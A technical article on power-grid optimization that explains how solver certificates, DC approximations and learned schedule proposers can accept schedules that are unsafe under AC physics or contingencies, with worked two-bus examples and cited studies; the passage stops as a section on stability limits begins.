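# Gaps between what a verifier checks and what matters in power-grid optimization

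## What a certified solver checks and what its certificate leaves open

Power-grid optimization uses mathematical programming to determine which power stations run, and at what output, so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost the network allows. Grid operators do this with general-purpose optimization solvers, which both find a schedule and check it against a written list of constraints, under a mathematical model of the grid. Machine learning can separate these two steps, with a trained neural network producing a schedule in a fraction of a second and a solver or simpler test then checking whether it is acceptable.

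The proposer is whatever produces the candidate schedule, such as a neural network, a conventional solver or a person. The verifier, or checker, is the procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate. Its guarantee is the certificate, which may cover only feasibility (the schedule breaks no constraint) or also closeness to the lowest possible cost. The certificate holds only for the constraints and grid model supplied to the verifier, so an accepted schedule can still be unsafe if either omits something that matters.

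### From the day-ahead forecast to real-time dispatch

In many parts of the United States, a non-profit system operator runs the wholesale electricity market. FERC, the federal energy regulator, describes the process in an overview updated in June 2026. In the day-ahead market, the operator forecasts the next day's demand, plant owners offer to produce in each hour, and the operator picks the cheapest mix that can meet the forecast. In the real-time market, the operator revises the plan every few minutes as demand shifts, the weather changes or equipment breaks. *Markets and Pricing* (Ferris, 2026) gives the interval as five minutes for New England's operator.

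The day-ahead step contains the hard decision. A large thermal unit costs money to start, has to stay on for a minimum time once it runs, and can raise its output only so fast. The operator therefore has to settle which units are on in each hour, a problem known as unit commitment. Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2019), in *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems*, write it with two kinds of variable: $x_{gt}$, which is 1 if generator $g$ runs in hour $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_{gt}$, its output. The solver minimizes total cost,

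$$\min_{x,y} \sum_g c_g(x_g, y_g),$$

while each generator stays within its own limits, total output equals total demand in every hour, and every line $l$ stays within its rating:

$$-F_l^c \le \sum_b \delta_{lb}^c \Big(\sum_{g \in G_b} y_{gt} - d_{bt}\Big) \le F_l^c .$$

The bracket is the generation at bus $b$ (a node of the network) minus the demand there. The factor $\delta_{lb}^c$ is the share of a megawatt injected at that bus that flows over line $l$, and $F_l^c$ is the line's limit. The superscript $c$ indicates which line has failed, with $c = 0$ meaning that every line is in service. When a line fails, the flows redistribute over the rest.

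That superscript brings in the N-1 criterion. European Union law defines it as the rule that, after a contingency, the elements still in operation can cope with the new situation without violating operational security limits. The law ties this test to a contingency list, which contains the failures that the operator simulates. For Xavier and colleagues, the list consists of the loss of each transmission line, one at a time. A large system can have more than 10,000 lines, and each needs a limit for each possible outage, so there can be hundreds of millions of constraints. They report that, in practice, operators use experience and outside processes to choose in advance which of these constraints to include in the problem.

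Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of choosing generator outputs once the on/off decisions are settled. The textbook chapter *DC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) contrasts it with economic dispatch, which treats the grid as a copper plate over which any amount of power can flow between any two points. OPF adds the lines and their limits. The DC model, a linear approximation that omits losses, reactive power and voltage changes, is widely used to clear markets. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026) set out a version of the full AC model in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*. It requires active and reactive power to balance at every bus, every voltage to lie in its permitted band, every line to stay under its limit, and every generator to respect bounds on both kinds of power.

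Time pressure explains the interest in learned proposers. MISO, which runs one of the largest electricity markets in North America, has three or four hours to turn the bids into a schedule and must solve the commitment problem several times in that period. When Xavier and colleagues wrote, solving a realistic large case to within 0.1% of the optimum took around 20 minutes. The network and the generators also hardly change from one day to the next, so yesterday's solutions hold a good deal of information about today's.

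### Three ways to join a learned model to a solver

While it searches, a unit-commitment solver tracks the cost $U$ of the cheapest feasible schedule found so far and a lower bound $L$ on the cost of any feasible schedule. It stops when $(U-L)/U$ drops below a tolerance such as 0.1%. The certificate of a full solve therefore guarantees that the schedule meets every constraint in the problem and that its cost is within the tolerance of the minimum.

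A warm start leaves both parts intact because the learned model supplies only a first guess, and the solver then works through the complete problem. Xavier and colleagues build the guess from the most similar past cases. They set a generator's status where more than nine in ten of those cases agree and leave the rest open. The solver repairs whatever does not fit. The guess can be quite poor. Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment*, trained a network to schedule 51 thermal units over 72 hours, and only about 31% of its raw predictions were feasible. One prediction matched the reference schedule in 98.7% of its entries but still broke the rules on minimum running and resting times. After repair and a warm-started solve, every schedule was feasible.

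In about 20% of the test cases, the pipeline also found a cheaper schedule than the solver did alone. This can happen because a solver may stop anywhere within the 0.25% tolerance, and two schedules with equally good certificates can differ in cost.

A warm start often saves little time, as *Machine Learning Assisted Approach for Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (2021) notes. Many methods therefore go further and freeze the decisions on which the learned model is most confident, so the solver cannot change them. Unlike a warm start, this changes the certificate. The schedule still satisfies every constraint, but the lower bound now applies to a smaller problem whose minimum may be higher. If the model has wrongly frozen a cheap generator in the off position, the solver can reach a 0.1% gap with a schedule that costs well above the true minimum.

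Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, tested freezing on a simplified Irish system. Freezing the confident "off" decisions of their best policy made the solver 3.8 to 8.5 times faster, but the schedules cost 0.10 to 0.25% more than the best known schedule, and 1.1% more in the worst single case. When they froze the same number of decisions from a policy that had only imitated earlier solver schedules, the worst case was 8.9%. The solver had a 0.1% target in all of these runs. Xavier and colleagues saw no loss of quality from their own version of freezing, which raised their average speed-up from 4.3-fold to 10.2-fold, but they say the faster result has no optimality guarantee.

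Most line limits never bind, so constraint removal can use a learned model to predict which ones matter and start the solver with only those. In the procedure of Xavier and colleagues, the program first solves this reduced problem. It then computes the flow on every line under every listed outage, adds back the limits with the worst violations, and solves again, repeating until no violation remains. The only harm from a wrong prediction is extra rounds of solving.

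The full certificate still holds because removing constraints cannot raise the minimum cost, so a lower bound for the reduced problem is also a lower bound for the complete one. Once the final schedule passes the re-check against the complete list, it is feasible for the complete problem and within the tolerance of its minimum. Without the re-check, the solver certifies a schedule for the shortened list only. *Cost-driven Screening of Network Constraints for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2021) warns that screening by machine learning alone can misidentify constraints and leave a problem that is no longer equivalent to the original.

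The neural network of Chen and colleagues proposes a solution directly instead of searching for one. It takes the loads and the DC solution and outputs corrected generator settings and voltages. A power-flow program then computes the remaining voltages, reactive outputs and line flows. The power balance holds by construction, but the computed quantities may fall outside their limits, so a checker has to test each one. If all of them pass, the certificate establishes that the solution is feasible under the AC model for this one set of loads, with the equipment in service as listed. It contains no lower bound, so it gives no guarantee about cost. The formulation also has no post-outage limits, so the check does not cover the N-1 criterion.

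Chen and colleagues report a 40-fold speed-up, a cost gap below 1% and an average constraint violation on the order of $10^{-4}$. These are good results, but they are statistics over test cases and don't certify any individual schedule. The average violation over thousands of limits can be tiny even when one line is loaded well above its rating.

### The accepted set and the safe set

The accepted set $A$ contains all schedules that meet the written constraints under the model. The safe set $S$ contains all schedules that the people responsible for the real grid would find acceptable under every condition relevant to that day. A checker that works correctly passes exactly the schedules in $A$, but people want a schedule in $S$.

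A false acceptance is a schedule in $A$ but outside $S$. A false rejection is a schedule in $S$ but outside $A$.

The Irish benchmark shows how far apart the two sets can be. Both Za'ter and colleagues and Pramita and O'Sullivan used a single-bus version of the system, which places every power station and customer at the same point, so there are no lines to overload. The 100% feasibility that Za'ter and colleagues report therefore applies to a grid without a network, with perfect forecasts of demand, wind and sun. Pramita and O'Sullivan also left out most of the benchmark's shutdown limits, so nearly every unit in their version may switch off from any output level. These simplifications are acceptable in research on solver speed, but they mean that what "feasible" means depends on the list of constraints and the model behind it.

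The lists of constraints used in real operation are longer, but they also leave things out. Chen (2024), in a public lecture on the market software of PJM, a large US grid operator, listed four groups of constraints: power balance, reserve requirements, transmission limits, and the limits of individual resources. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification*, a paper from the body that sets North American reliability standards, proposes a definition of operating limits that includes equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits, before and after a contingency. The PJM list has no separate group for voltage or stability. Where these constrain the schedule, they have to enter the optimization in another form, such as a cap on the flow over certain lines.

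Solvers can also exceed some written limits by incurring a penalty. Michael Brooks, in the trade publication RTO Insider, describes the penalty factors in market software, which set the highest price an operator will pay to redispatch generators before it lets the flow on a line exceed its limit. Above that price, the software allows the overload and adds a charge to the objective. Pramita and O'Sullivan's formulation treats unserved demand the same way, with a penalty of \$12,533 per megawatt-hour. A schedule that leaves customers without power can therefore be formally feasible, so the two researchers had to add a separate test for feasibility in the ordinary sense, requiring less than 1 MWh of unserved demand.

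A checker can falsely reject a schedule when its written rule is stricter than safe operation requires. European Union law recognizes "transitory admissible overloads", which equipment can bear for a limited time without damage. It also counts the grid as in its normal state if available remedial actions would bring it back within limits after a contingency. A checker that applies only the permanent ratings and does not model remedial actions will reject schedules that an operator could run safely.

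A false rejection wastes money because the operator runs a more expensive schedule than necessary, while a false acceptance puts supply at risk. Za'ter and colleagues built a similar asymmetry into their training, where missing a generator that should run counts one and a half times as much as running one needlessly. Adding a cautious margin to the constraints reduces false acceptances at the expense of more false rejections, but it doesn't protect against hazards that no constraint describes.

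### Requirement, model and evaluation gaps

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, provide terms for the causes of the difference between $A$ and $S$. They wrote about AI agents that produce software, but the structure applies to grids with little change. An evaluator $E$ tests an implementation $P$ against requirements $R$ under an environment model $M$, and the developer or agent revises $P$ until $E(P,R,M) = \text{pass}$. Two things that nobody has fully written down are outside that loop: $I$, what the responsible people intend, and $W$, the real world in which $P$ will run. For a grid, $P$ is the schedule, $E$ the solver's check, $R$ the list of constraints and $M$ the network model with its data and forecasts.

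The requirement gap is the difference between $R$ and $I$. Suppose a region's operators always want a certain old plant running in a heat wave, but no constraint requires it. The solver leaves the plant off because it is expensive. Such cases are common enough that the industry has a term for them, "operator-initiated commitments". FERC's *Operator-Initiated Commitments in RTO and ISO Markets* uses the term for units that staff switch on outside the market's own economics, and connects them with the difficulty of building all relevant physical and operational constraints into the market process.

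The model gap is the difference between $M$ and $W$. For example, the list may contain the right rule, that no generator must change its output faster than it can, while the data file gives a unit's ramp rate from twenty years ago. The check then tests the schedule against that outdated rate.

The evaluation gap exists when $E$ passes a schedule that violates $R$ even under $M$. For example, a learned model may drop a line limit as irrelevant, and the solver may then overload that line. Without a re-check of the dropped limit, $E$ passes the schedule, although a check under $M$ would have revealed the violation.

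A real case can involve both a model gap and a requirement gap. A single-bus model, for example, omits both the lines (a model gap) and the line limits (a requirement gap). Krentsel and colleagues also list incidents under more than one heading. The distinction still matters for repairs, because the wrong ramp rate and the missing rule about the old plant need separate fixes.

A false acceptance need not cause trouble, because the condition that would expose it may never occur. For example, a schedule that could not survive the loss of a particular transformer does no harm on a day when that transformer keeps working. A schedule can also be acceptable when the checker passes it at noon but unacceptable at three because a plant has since lost half its capacity. Trouble-free operation is therefore weak evidence that the check was adequate, and an incident alone does not prove that it was deficient.

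A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. For fixed $R$ and $M$, it establishes that $P$ satisfies $R$ in every case that $M$ admits, provided that the proof system and the software under it are correct. Grid schedules are easier to check in this way than programs. A program can run in more ways than any test suite can try, but a fixed schedule under the DC model must satisfy only a finite list of inequalities, so a computer can evaluate all of them. Numerical tolerance and ordinary bugs remain as sources of error. The proof takes $R$ and $M$ as premises and does not test them. A second, independent solver would catch errors in the first, but given the same file, it would accept the same schedule even if a plant no longer matched the file's description.

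Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in an open and changing world, the operator generally cannot certify the other two gaps closed by another route. To certify the requirement gap closed, the operator would have to show that $R$ permits exactly the schedules that responsible people would accept. Part of what those people want is tacit, so they judge a concrete case more readily than they state the rule behind it. They also discover preferences when a case surprises them. Their verdicts on every possible case cannot be collected in advance, because that would require a complete description of the conditions that might matter. A statistical model of their judgment fails as well, because it can match every past verdict and still differ from the next one.

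No reasoning within $M$ can rule out a model gap, because whether $M$ omits something important depends on what lies outside $M$. An engineer can add detail, but the larger model may also omit something important, and so may a formal specification of the real world, which would itself be a model. Testing on the real system helps, but only within limits, because no operator will trip its main lines on a winter evening to check a schedule. The system also changes as equipment ages and owners connect new plant.

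This argument about certification does not show that either gap is large, or that effort to narrow them is wasted. Krentsel and colleagues give a case in which both can close. For an 8-bit adder whose only task is to output $(x+y) \bmod 256$, the requirement is exact and the model can contain every possible input. If timing, power consumption or behaviour under faults also mattered, it would again be an open question whether the gaps close. Parts of the grid problem resemble the adder. Arithmetic can settle whether the hourly outputs in a schedule add up to the forecast demand, but not whether the forecast is right or whether the machines will follow the schedule. For those questions, the size of the gap is an empirical matter and differs from one omission to the next.

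This point is much older than learned proposers, and Krentsel and colleagues trace it through several fields. In *No Silver Bullet* (1987), Frederick Brooks stressed how hard it is to decide precisely what to build, which is the requirement gap from the developer's point of view. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that formal correctness within a model cannot establish that the model represents the world adequately. John McCarthy had encountered the difficulty in artificial intelligence by 1977. He called it the qualification problem, meaning that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended result.

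## Losses, voltage and reactive power missing from the DC model

Grid operators run unit commitment and real-time dispatch on the DC model, so the certificate on a market schedule covers active power only. The schedule may contain too little generation, because real lines lose power as heat. It may also leave voltages too low or require more reactive power than the generators can produce. These omissions are model gaps, and the missing voltage limits are also a requirement gap. The equations for a single line show where each omission comes from.

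### From the AC equations of one line to the DC model

In an alternating-current grid, the voltage at every bus rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Bus $i$ has a voltage magnitude $V_i$ and a phase angle $\delta_i$, which measures how far its cycle runs ahead of or behind a reference. A line has a resistance $r$, which turns some of the power into heat, and a reactance $x$, which comes from the magnetic field around the conductor. Engineers usually express voltage, power, resistance and reactance per unit, as multiples of a base value. A voltage of 1.0 is the nominal voltage, and a load of 1.0 on a 100 MW base is 100 MW.

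For a line between buses $i$ and $j$, let $\delta = \delta_i - \delta_j$, $g = r/(r^2+x^2)$ and $b = x/(r^2+x^2)$. The active power $P_{ij}$ and reactive power $Q_{ij}$ that enter the line at bus $i$ are

$$P_{ij} = g\,(V_i^2 - V_iV_j\cos\delta) + b\,V_iV_j\sin\delta,$$

$$Q_{ij} = b\,(V_i^2 - V_iV_j\cos\delta) - g\,V_iV_j\sin\delta.$$

These equations leave out the line's capacitance to ground, which changes only the reactive part. *Optimization in Modern Power Systems* (Chatzivasileiadis, 2018) derives the DC model from the AC equations with three main assumptions.

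The first is that resistance is zero. Then $g = 0$ and $b = 1/x$, which leaves

$$P_{ij} = \frac{V_iV_j\sin\delta}{x}, \qquad Q_{ij} = \frac{V_i^2 - V_iV_j\cos\delta}{x}.$$

The DC model assumes that lines have no resistance, so it omits their losses. In the full equations, the power entering a line at one end exceeds the power leaving at the other by $g\,(V_i^2 + V_j^2 - 2V_iV_j\cos\delta)$, which is zero when the conductance $g$ is zero. The assumption is often reasonable at high voltage, where many networks have a ratio of resistance to reactance below 0.2 (Simpson-Porco, 2017, *A Theory of Solvability for Lossless Power Flow Equations*). It fails in local distribution networks, where resistance and reactance can be similar in size.

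Next, the derivation sets every voltage magnitude to 1.0, so that $P_{ij} = \sin\delta / x$. Voltages fixed at 1.0 can never leave their permitted band, so the check no longer tests any voltage limits. Generators and other equipment hold the voltage steady at many buses, which is the justification for this step, but Chatzivasileiadis points out that a significant number of transmission buses have no such control.

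The last assumption is that the angle difference is small, so that $\sin\delta \approx \delta$ in radians and

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\delta_i - \delta_j}{x}.$$

At an angle difference of 30 degrees, the linear formula's error is about 5%. The bigger problem is that the formula has no maximum flow, while the lossless AC equation limits the line to $V_iV_j/x$ because a sine cannot exceed 1.

For small angles $\cos\delta$ is also close to 1, so $Q_{ij}$ is close to zero when both voltages are 1.0. The DC model therefore drops the reactive power equation and the limits on each generator's reactive output. It also changes how line limits are checked. A conductor heats up because of its current, which is $\sqrt{P^2+Q^2}/V$. With $Q = 0$ and $V = 1$, the current equals the active power, so the DC check compares only active power with the line's rating. A line that carries mostly reactive power can pass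 this check even when it is overloaded.

### A load that passes the DC check and has no AC solution

In a simple example, a source holds its voltage at 1.0 and feeds a single load over one line. The line has a reactance of 0.4, zero resistance and a limit of 1.5. The load has unity power factor, so it draws active power $P$ and no reactive power. The load's voltage must be at least 0.95.

The DC check compares $P$ with 1.5 and accepts any load up to that value. For the AC model, let $V$ be the voltage at the load and $\delta$ the angle across the line. Active and reactive power must both balance at the load:

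$$P = \frac{V\sin\delta}{0.4}, \qquad 0 = \frac{V\cos\delta - V^2}{0.4}.$$

The second equation gives $V = \cos\delta$. Substituting this into the first and eliminating the angle gives

$$V^2 = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\,(0.4P)^2}}{2}.$$

For a load of 1.0, the square root is 0.6 and the higher solution is $V = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894$. That is below both the limit of 0.95 and the looser limit of 0.9 that some systems use. For a load of 1.3, the expression under the root is negative, so no voltage satisfies the equations. The largest load with a solution is $1/(2 \times 0.4) = 1.25$.

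| Load | DC check | AC voltage at the load | Line current | Reactive power from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | passes | 0.956 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 1.00 | passes | 0.894 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 1.20 | passes | 0.800 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 1.25 | passes | 0.707 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 1.30 | passes | no solution | – | – |

The DC result for a load of 1.3 looks normal. The flow is 13% under the limit, and the angle is 0.52 radians, or just under 30 degrees, which engineers commonly consider small. But if the rating of 1.5 refers to current, the line already reaches its limit at a load of 1.2.

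*Lecture 22* (Birchfield, 2025) gives the general limit for a lossless line with reactive load $Q$ as $xP^2 + Q = 1/(4x)$. In this example, a load of 1.0 has no solution once it also draws more than 0.225 of reactive power. The DC check gives the same answer regardless of reactive demand, because it does not include $Q$.

The DC model can also be right about the same line. Overbye, Cheng and Sun (2004), in *A Comparison of the AC and DC Power Flow Models for LMP*, contrast a two-bus grid like this one with another where generators at both ends hold the voltage at 1.0. There, the line can carry 1.3 if the generator at the receiving end supplies about 0.36 of reactive power. By setting $V = 1$, the DC model therefore assumes that equipment near the load will provide this reactive power, although the schedule reserves none.

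### Voltage collapse

For any load below 1.25, the example has two voltage solutions. At a load of 1.0, they are 0.894 and 0.447. A grid normally operates at the higher voltage, where it needs less current to deliver the same power. As the load grows, the two solutions approach each other, and at 1.25 they merge at 0.707. Above that load, there is no solution. A plot of voltage against load is shaped like a nose, with the greatest possible load at its tip.

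Birchfield explains that a line consumes reactive power equal to $xI^2$, where $I$ is the current. More reactive flow lowers the voltage, and at a lower voltage the load needs more current to draw the same power, so the line consumes even more reactive power. In the table, a 20% increase in load from 1.0 to 1.2 raises the reactive power from the source by 80%.

The absence of a solution at 1.3 means that the load cannot actually draw 1.3. What it draws instead depends on the type of load. A plain resistor that would draw 1.3 at nominal voltage would receive about 1.02 at a voltage of 0.887. Real demand often falls in this way at first and then recovers. Mansour and Cañizares, in *Voltage Stability*, put the recovery time at several seconds to minutes, as transformers restore the voltage on the customers' side and other equipment responds. As the load recovers toward 1.3, it draws more current.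 Past the tip of the nose, however, more current delivers less power, so the voltage keeps falling until equipment disconnects or operators cut off customers, a process called voltage collapse. Whether controls can stop it in time depends on dynamics, which steady-state equations do not cover.

An outage can cause voltage collapse without any increase in load, by lowering the maximum load the system can supply. Mansour and Cañizares give the example of a line whose reactance rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when part of the transmission system fails. With a load of 0.7 and a quarter as much reactive demand, the power-flow equations have a solution before the failure but not after it. If the generator can supply at most 0.5 of reactive power, the same failure causes a collapse at a load of 0.6.

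According to *Voltage collapse in complex power grids* (Simpson-Porco, Dörfler and Bullo, 2016), voltage collapse and related instabilities contributed to blackouts in Scandinavia and the northeastern United States in 2003, Athens in 2004 and Brazil in 2009. The paper also warns that the usual remedy, installing capacitor banks, makes the danger harder to detect. The banks produce reactive power, which raises the voltage near the load and keeps it within limits while the margin to collapse shrinks.

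Suppose the two-bus grid has a capacitor bank that produces 0.5 of reactive power at nominal voltage, and the line's rating allows a slightly higher current. A load of 1.5 now has a voltage of exactly 1.0, but the greatest possible load is 1.5625, a margin of only 4%. Without the capacitor, a load of 1.0 has a voltage of 0.894 and a margin of 25%. The first case passes a voltage check and the second fails, even though the first is much closer to collapse. Switching from the DC to the AC model therefore does not remove the hazard unless the check also measures the margin.

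A large network has no simple formula for this limit, so engineers solve the AC equations by iteration. Simpson-Porco notes that when the iteration fails, the equations may have no solution, or the method may have started from a poor guess or become numerically unstable. Overbye and colleagues point out that even when the iteration succeeds, it sometimes finds one of the unwanted low-voltage solutions.

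### Why a DC dispatch is never AC feasible

In *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, Baker (2019) proved that, under mild assumptions, no set of generator outputs satisfies both the DC-OPF and AC-OPF constraints. This applies to every feasible point of the DC problem, not just the cheapest one.

The proof compares total generation with total demand. In the DC model, the power leaving each bus is a sum of terms $b_{im}(\delta_i - \delta_m)$, one for each neighbouring bus $m$. Summed over all buses, each line appears twice with opposite signs, so the terms cancel. Let $p_j$ be the output of generator $j$ and $d_i$ the demand at bus $i$. Then

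$$\text{DC:}\quad \sum_j p_j = \sum_i d_i, \qquad\qquad \text{AC:}\quad \sum_j p_j = \sum_i d_i + \text{losses} > \sum_i d_i .$$

One list of outputs cannot have both totals, so the two feasible sets have no point in common.

Baker makes four assumptions. Each load draws a fixed amount of active and reactive power, so demand cannot shrink to cover the shortfall. Power flows on at least one line. Every line has positive resistance and reactance, so the flow causes losses. The matrix that describes the lines is symmetric, which makes the terms cancel. The two-bus example breaks the assumption of positive resistance, and its dispatch of 0.7 is feasible under both models. With a resistance of 0.04, the line would lose about 0.023 when delivering 0.7, so a source scheduled at exactly 0.7 would produce too little.

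Market software can allow for losses by adding an estimate of them to demand. Baker argues that the resulting DC solution is still infeasible, but this part of the argument is weaker. It treats every conductance term in a bus's balance equation as positive, although the bus's own term has the opposite sign to its neighbours' terms and can offset them. It also requires the grid to keep the DC solution's angles and its voltages of exactly 1.0. An operator needs only the generator outputs from that solution and can let voltages and angles settle at other values.

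Baker's proof does not measure how far a dispatch is from feasibility, and even a tiny shortfall in generation makes a dispatch infeasible. In 5,000 runs on a 14-bus test system, Baker found that the gap in total generation widened as load increased. Baker also remarks that "no dispatch solution is 'AC infeasible'" in the physical sense, since power flows obey physics whatever the schedule. In normal operation, other generators make up the difference, but too little generation may cause a brownout or an outage.

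### How often a DC dispatch can be repaired

In *Towards AC Feasibility of DCOPF Dispatch*, Boateng, Bent and colleagues (2025) accept Baker's result and ask how easily an operator can turn a DC dispatch into an acceptable AC operating point. They tested more than 10,000 scenarios with random changes in demand on standard grid models. In each scenario, a solver computes a DC dispatch using either the ordinary lossless model or one of three versions that estimate line losses. An AC power-flow program then uses the generator outputs to calculate voltages, reactive power and line flows.

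A conventional power-flow program assigns the whole mismatch between generation and demand to one "slack" generator. Boateng and colleagues instead divide it among all generators, giving each a share in proportion to its headroom, the difference between its scheduled and maximum output, so a unit already scheduled at its maximum takes none.

The program also enforces limits on each generator's reactive power. A generator holds its voltage at the set value until it reaches a limit. The program then fixes its reactive output at that limit and lets the voltage change. Engineers call this PV/PQ switching, because the bus changes from one with known active power $P$ and voltage $V$ to one with known $P$ and reactive power $Q$.

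The largest test grid has 13,659 buses. The table gives the number of violated limits when the program starts from the ordinary lossless DC dispatch at base demand.

| AC power-flow method | Active power | Reactive power | Voltage | Line and transformer loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slack generator, no reactive limits | 1 | 1,215 | 19 | 68 |
| One slack generator, PV/PQ switching | 1 | 0 | 213 | 93 |
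| Shared mismatch, no reactive limits | 0 | 1,003 | 22 | 40 |
| Shared mismatch and PV/PQ switching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single active power violation in the first row is large, with the slack generator exceeding its limit by 43 per unit, or 4,300 MW on the customary base of 100 MW. In the second row, generators stop at their reactive power limits and can no longer hold their voltage, so voltage violations rise from 19 to 213. Only combining both measures removes all the violations.

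Even after the full repair procedure, two of the three loss-aware DC models left violations on the 13,659-bus grid. The model with linear loss factors left 7 voltage and 24 loading violations, the worst a 15.65% overload. A second linear approximation left 3 voltage and 21 loading violations. The third model, which uses a quadratic formula for losses, left none on this grid, and Boateng and colleagues recommend it as the most consistent. However, it left one voltage and two loading violations on a 1,354-bus grid and one overload of 4.3% on a 2,869-bus grid. Violations also remained on a 2,000-bus model of Texas, which Boateng and colleagues attribute to that grid's high ratio of resistance to reactance.

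The reported results include only runs in which the power-flow program converged. A scenario with no AC solution, such as the load of 1.3 in the two-bus grid, cannot converge and is therefore missing from the statistics. The procedure is also slow, taking about two hours on the largest grid, compared with about two minutes for solving the AC-OPF directly.

Van Boven and Baker (2025), in *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow*, had less success on smaller but heavily loaded test systems. They kept the active outputs set by the market for all generators except the slack generator, and drew 10,000 samples with demand of up to 85% of available generation. Plain AC power flow met the reactive and voltage limits in 4.5% of samples on a 14-bus system and in none on systems with 57 and 300 buses. Enforcing reactive limits raised the share to 47.6% on the 14-bus system and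 13.7% on the 57-bus system. Their method, which gives up a generator's voltage setting to hold the voltage constant at a load bus, raised it to 54.2% and 72.5%. On the 300-bus system, every sample still broke a limit. These tests did not count overloaded lines.

The two studies use different grids, loads and rules for moving generators, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Together they show that repair often works, but not always, so an operator has to run the AC calculation for each schedule and check the result against the limits.

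### The cost of the smallest repair

A successful repair also changes the market's schedule. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) estimates the smallest number of generators an operator would have to adjust to make an approximate solution AC feasible, and what that would cost.

An exact answer would need a yes-or-no variable for each generator inside the nonlinear AC problem, which is intractable for large grids. Johnson and Shin therefore use two simpler steps. They first solve the AC-OPF with a penalty on every change from the approximate dispatch,

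$$\min\; \text{cost} + \lambda \sum_k |P_k - P_k^{\text{approx}}| .$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ starts so high that generators depart from their scheduled output only where necessary. Repeatedly halving $\lambda$ lets more generators depart from schedule, and the order in which they do so gives a ranking. In the second step, the solver may change the active output of only the first $m$ generators in the ranking. The smallest $m$ that lets the solver serve all demand within the AC limits is the estimated minimum repair.

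Johnson and Shin applied this to a public library of grid models, excluding cases where a method failed to converge. They compared the DC model with two convex relaxations and with the AC-OPF itself, solved to a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-8}$. The relaxations loosen the AC constraints to make the problem convex, a form that solvers handle well, so their solutions may violate the original constraints.

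| Approximate method | Share of generation capacity in the adjusted units | Average cost increase |
|---|---|---|
| DC-OPF | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| Second-order cone relaxation | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| Quadratic convex relaxation | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| AC-OPF, loose tolerance | 6.1% | 0.42% |

The cost increase is relative to the AC-OPF solved to the tight tolerance. The relaxations need slightly more adjustment than the DC model but are cheaper. Johnson and Shin suggest that the relaxations are cheaper because they represent losses and reactive power, which brings their dispatch closer in cost to the AC optimum. On a model of the French grid with 6,515 buses, the DC solution and both relaxations each needed 152 adjustable generators, and the cost rose by 1.95% for the DC model and 1.18% for the relaxations.

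The 15.6% figure is the total capacity of the units whose output has to change, however small the change, so a 500 MW plant that moves by 1 MW counts as 500 MW.

Johnson and Shin describe the cost as a lower bound on what operators' own procedures add. This holds only for procedures that adjust just a few selected generators, because adjusting more can be cheaper. When Boateng and colleagues spread the mismatch over all units with headroom on the 13,659-bus grid, the cost was within 0.13% of the AC optimum. Other simplifications push the estimate up or down. The method adjusts voltage and reactive power freely, which real operators may not be able to do. Its ranking is a heuristic, and its solver finds local optima, which may not be global. The study does not include the N-1 criterion or dispatches from machine-learning models.

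### When the gap is dangerous, and why operators accept it

The loose-tolerance result shows that "AC feasible" is a strict standard, since even a solution of the full AC problem needs some repair if the solver stops slightly early. A dispatch that is not AC feasible as computed may therefore lack only the few megawatts lost in the lines, which generators with headroom can supply. The dangerous cases are dispatches that, even after this correction, leave the grid with a voltage or current outside its limits, no reactive power in reserve, or no operating point at all. Baker's theorem covers both harmless and dangerous cases, so an operator cannot use it to determine which kind a given dispatch is.

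The distinction also determines what counts as a false acceptance. If operators test each DC schedule with an AC calculation and correct it before use, an error in the DC check costs money but need not endanger supply. Many US operators do this, repeating the two calculations until the result is acceptable. According to Van Boven and Baker, they can also change transfers between neighbouring areas, switch lines, adjust transformers or capacitor banks, or solve the DC problem again with tighter limits. The danger is greater where the DC check is the last one, or where the AC calculation comes too late for any of these options.

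In exchange, the DC model greatly reduces computation. Its equations are linear, so the dispatch problem is convex and a solver can find the true minimum cost. Johnson and Shin no longer regard the AC-OPF alone as a major computational obstacle, but they say that combining unit commitment with the full AC equations at the scale of a real market remains an open problem.

The DC model's speed advantage grows when testing outages, because a program can find the effect of losing a line from fixed factors that it computes once and reuses. Overbye and colleagues considered a model of the eastern North American grid with 57,000 lines. At one second per AC solution, testing the loss of each line separately would take almost 16 hours on one processor.

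The DC results are also often close to the AC results. On a 37-bus system, Overbye and colleagues added the losses to the DC demand and found an average error of 1.25 MW per line in the active flow. The two models agreed less about when limits restricted the dispatch. Over 126 levels of demand, this happened in 330 cases in the AC optimization and 254 in the DC optimization. One connection between two voltage levels was at its limit in 20 of the AC solutions and in none of the DC solutions.

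The two-bus grid also shows that a flow cap is a weak substitute for a missing voltage limit. Lowering the line limit from 1.5 to 0.74 would make the DC check reject loads of both 1.0 and 1.3, and would keep the voltage at or above 0.95 only if the load draws no reactive power. If the load also draws 0.1 of reactive power, the safe cap falls to about 0.30, and a check that still uses 0.74 accepts schedules that break the voltage limit.

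## Stability limits missing from steady-state checks

An AC power-flow solution describes a grid in steady state. It shows that an acceptable operating point exists, but not that the grid will reach that point after a disturbance or stay there. That depends on how generators, controls and protective relays behave over the next few seconds, which the power-flow equations can't represent because they have no time variable. An N-1 check that solves these equations again for each outage covers the steady state before a failure and a possible one after it, but not the transition between them.

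Between one steady state and the next, generators can fall out of step with each other, power can swing back and forth across the grid, frequency can drop, and voltage can change faster than the controls respond. All of these happened in the half hour that ended with the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

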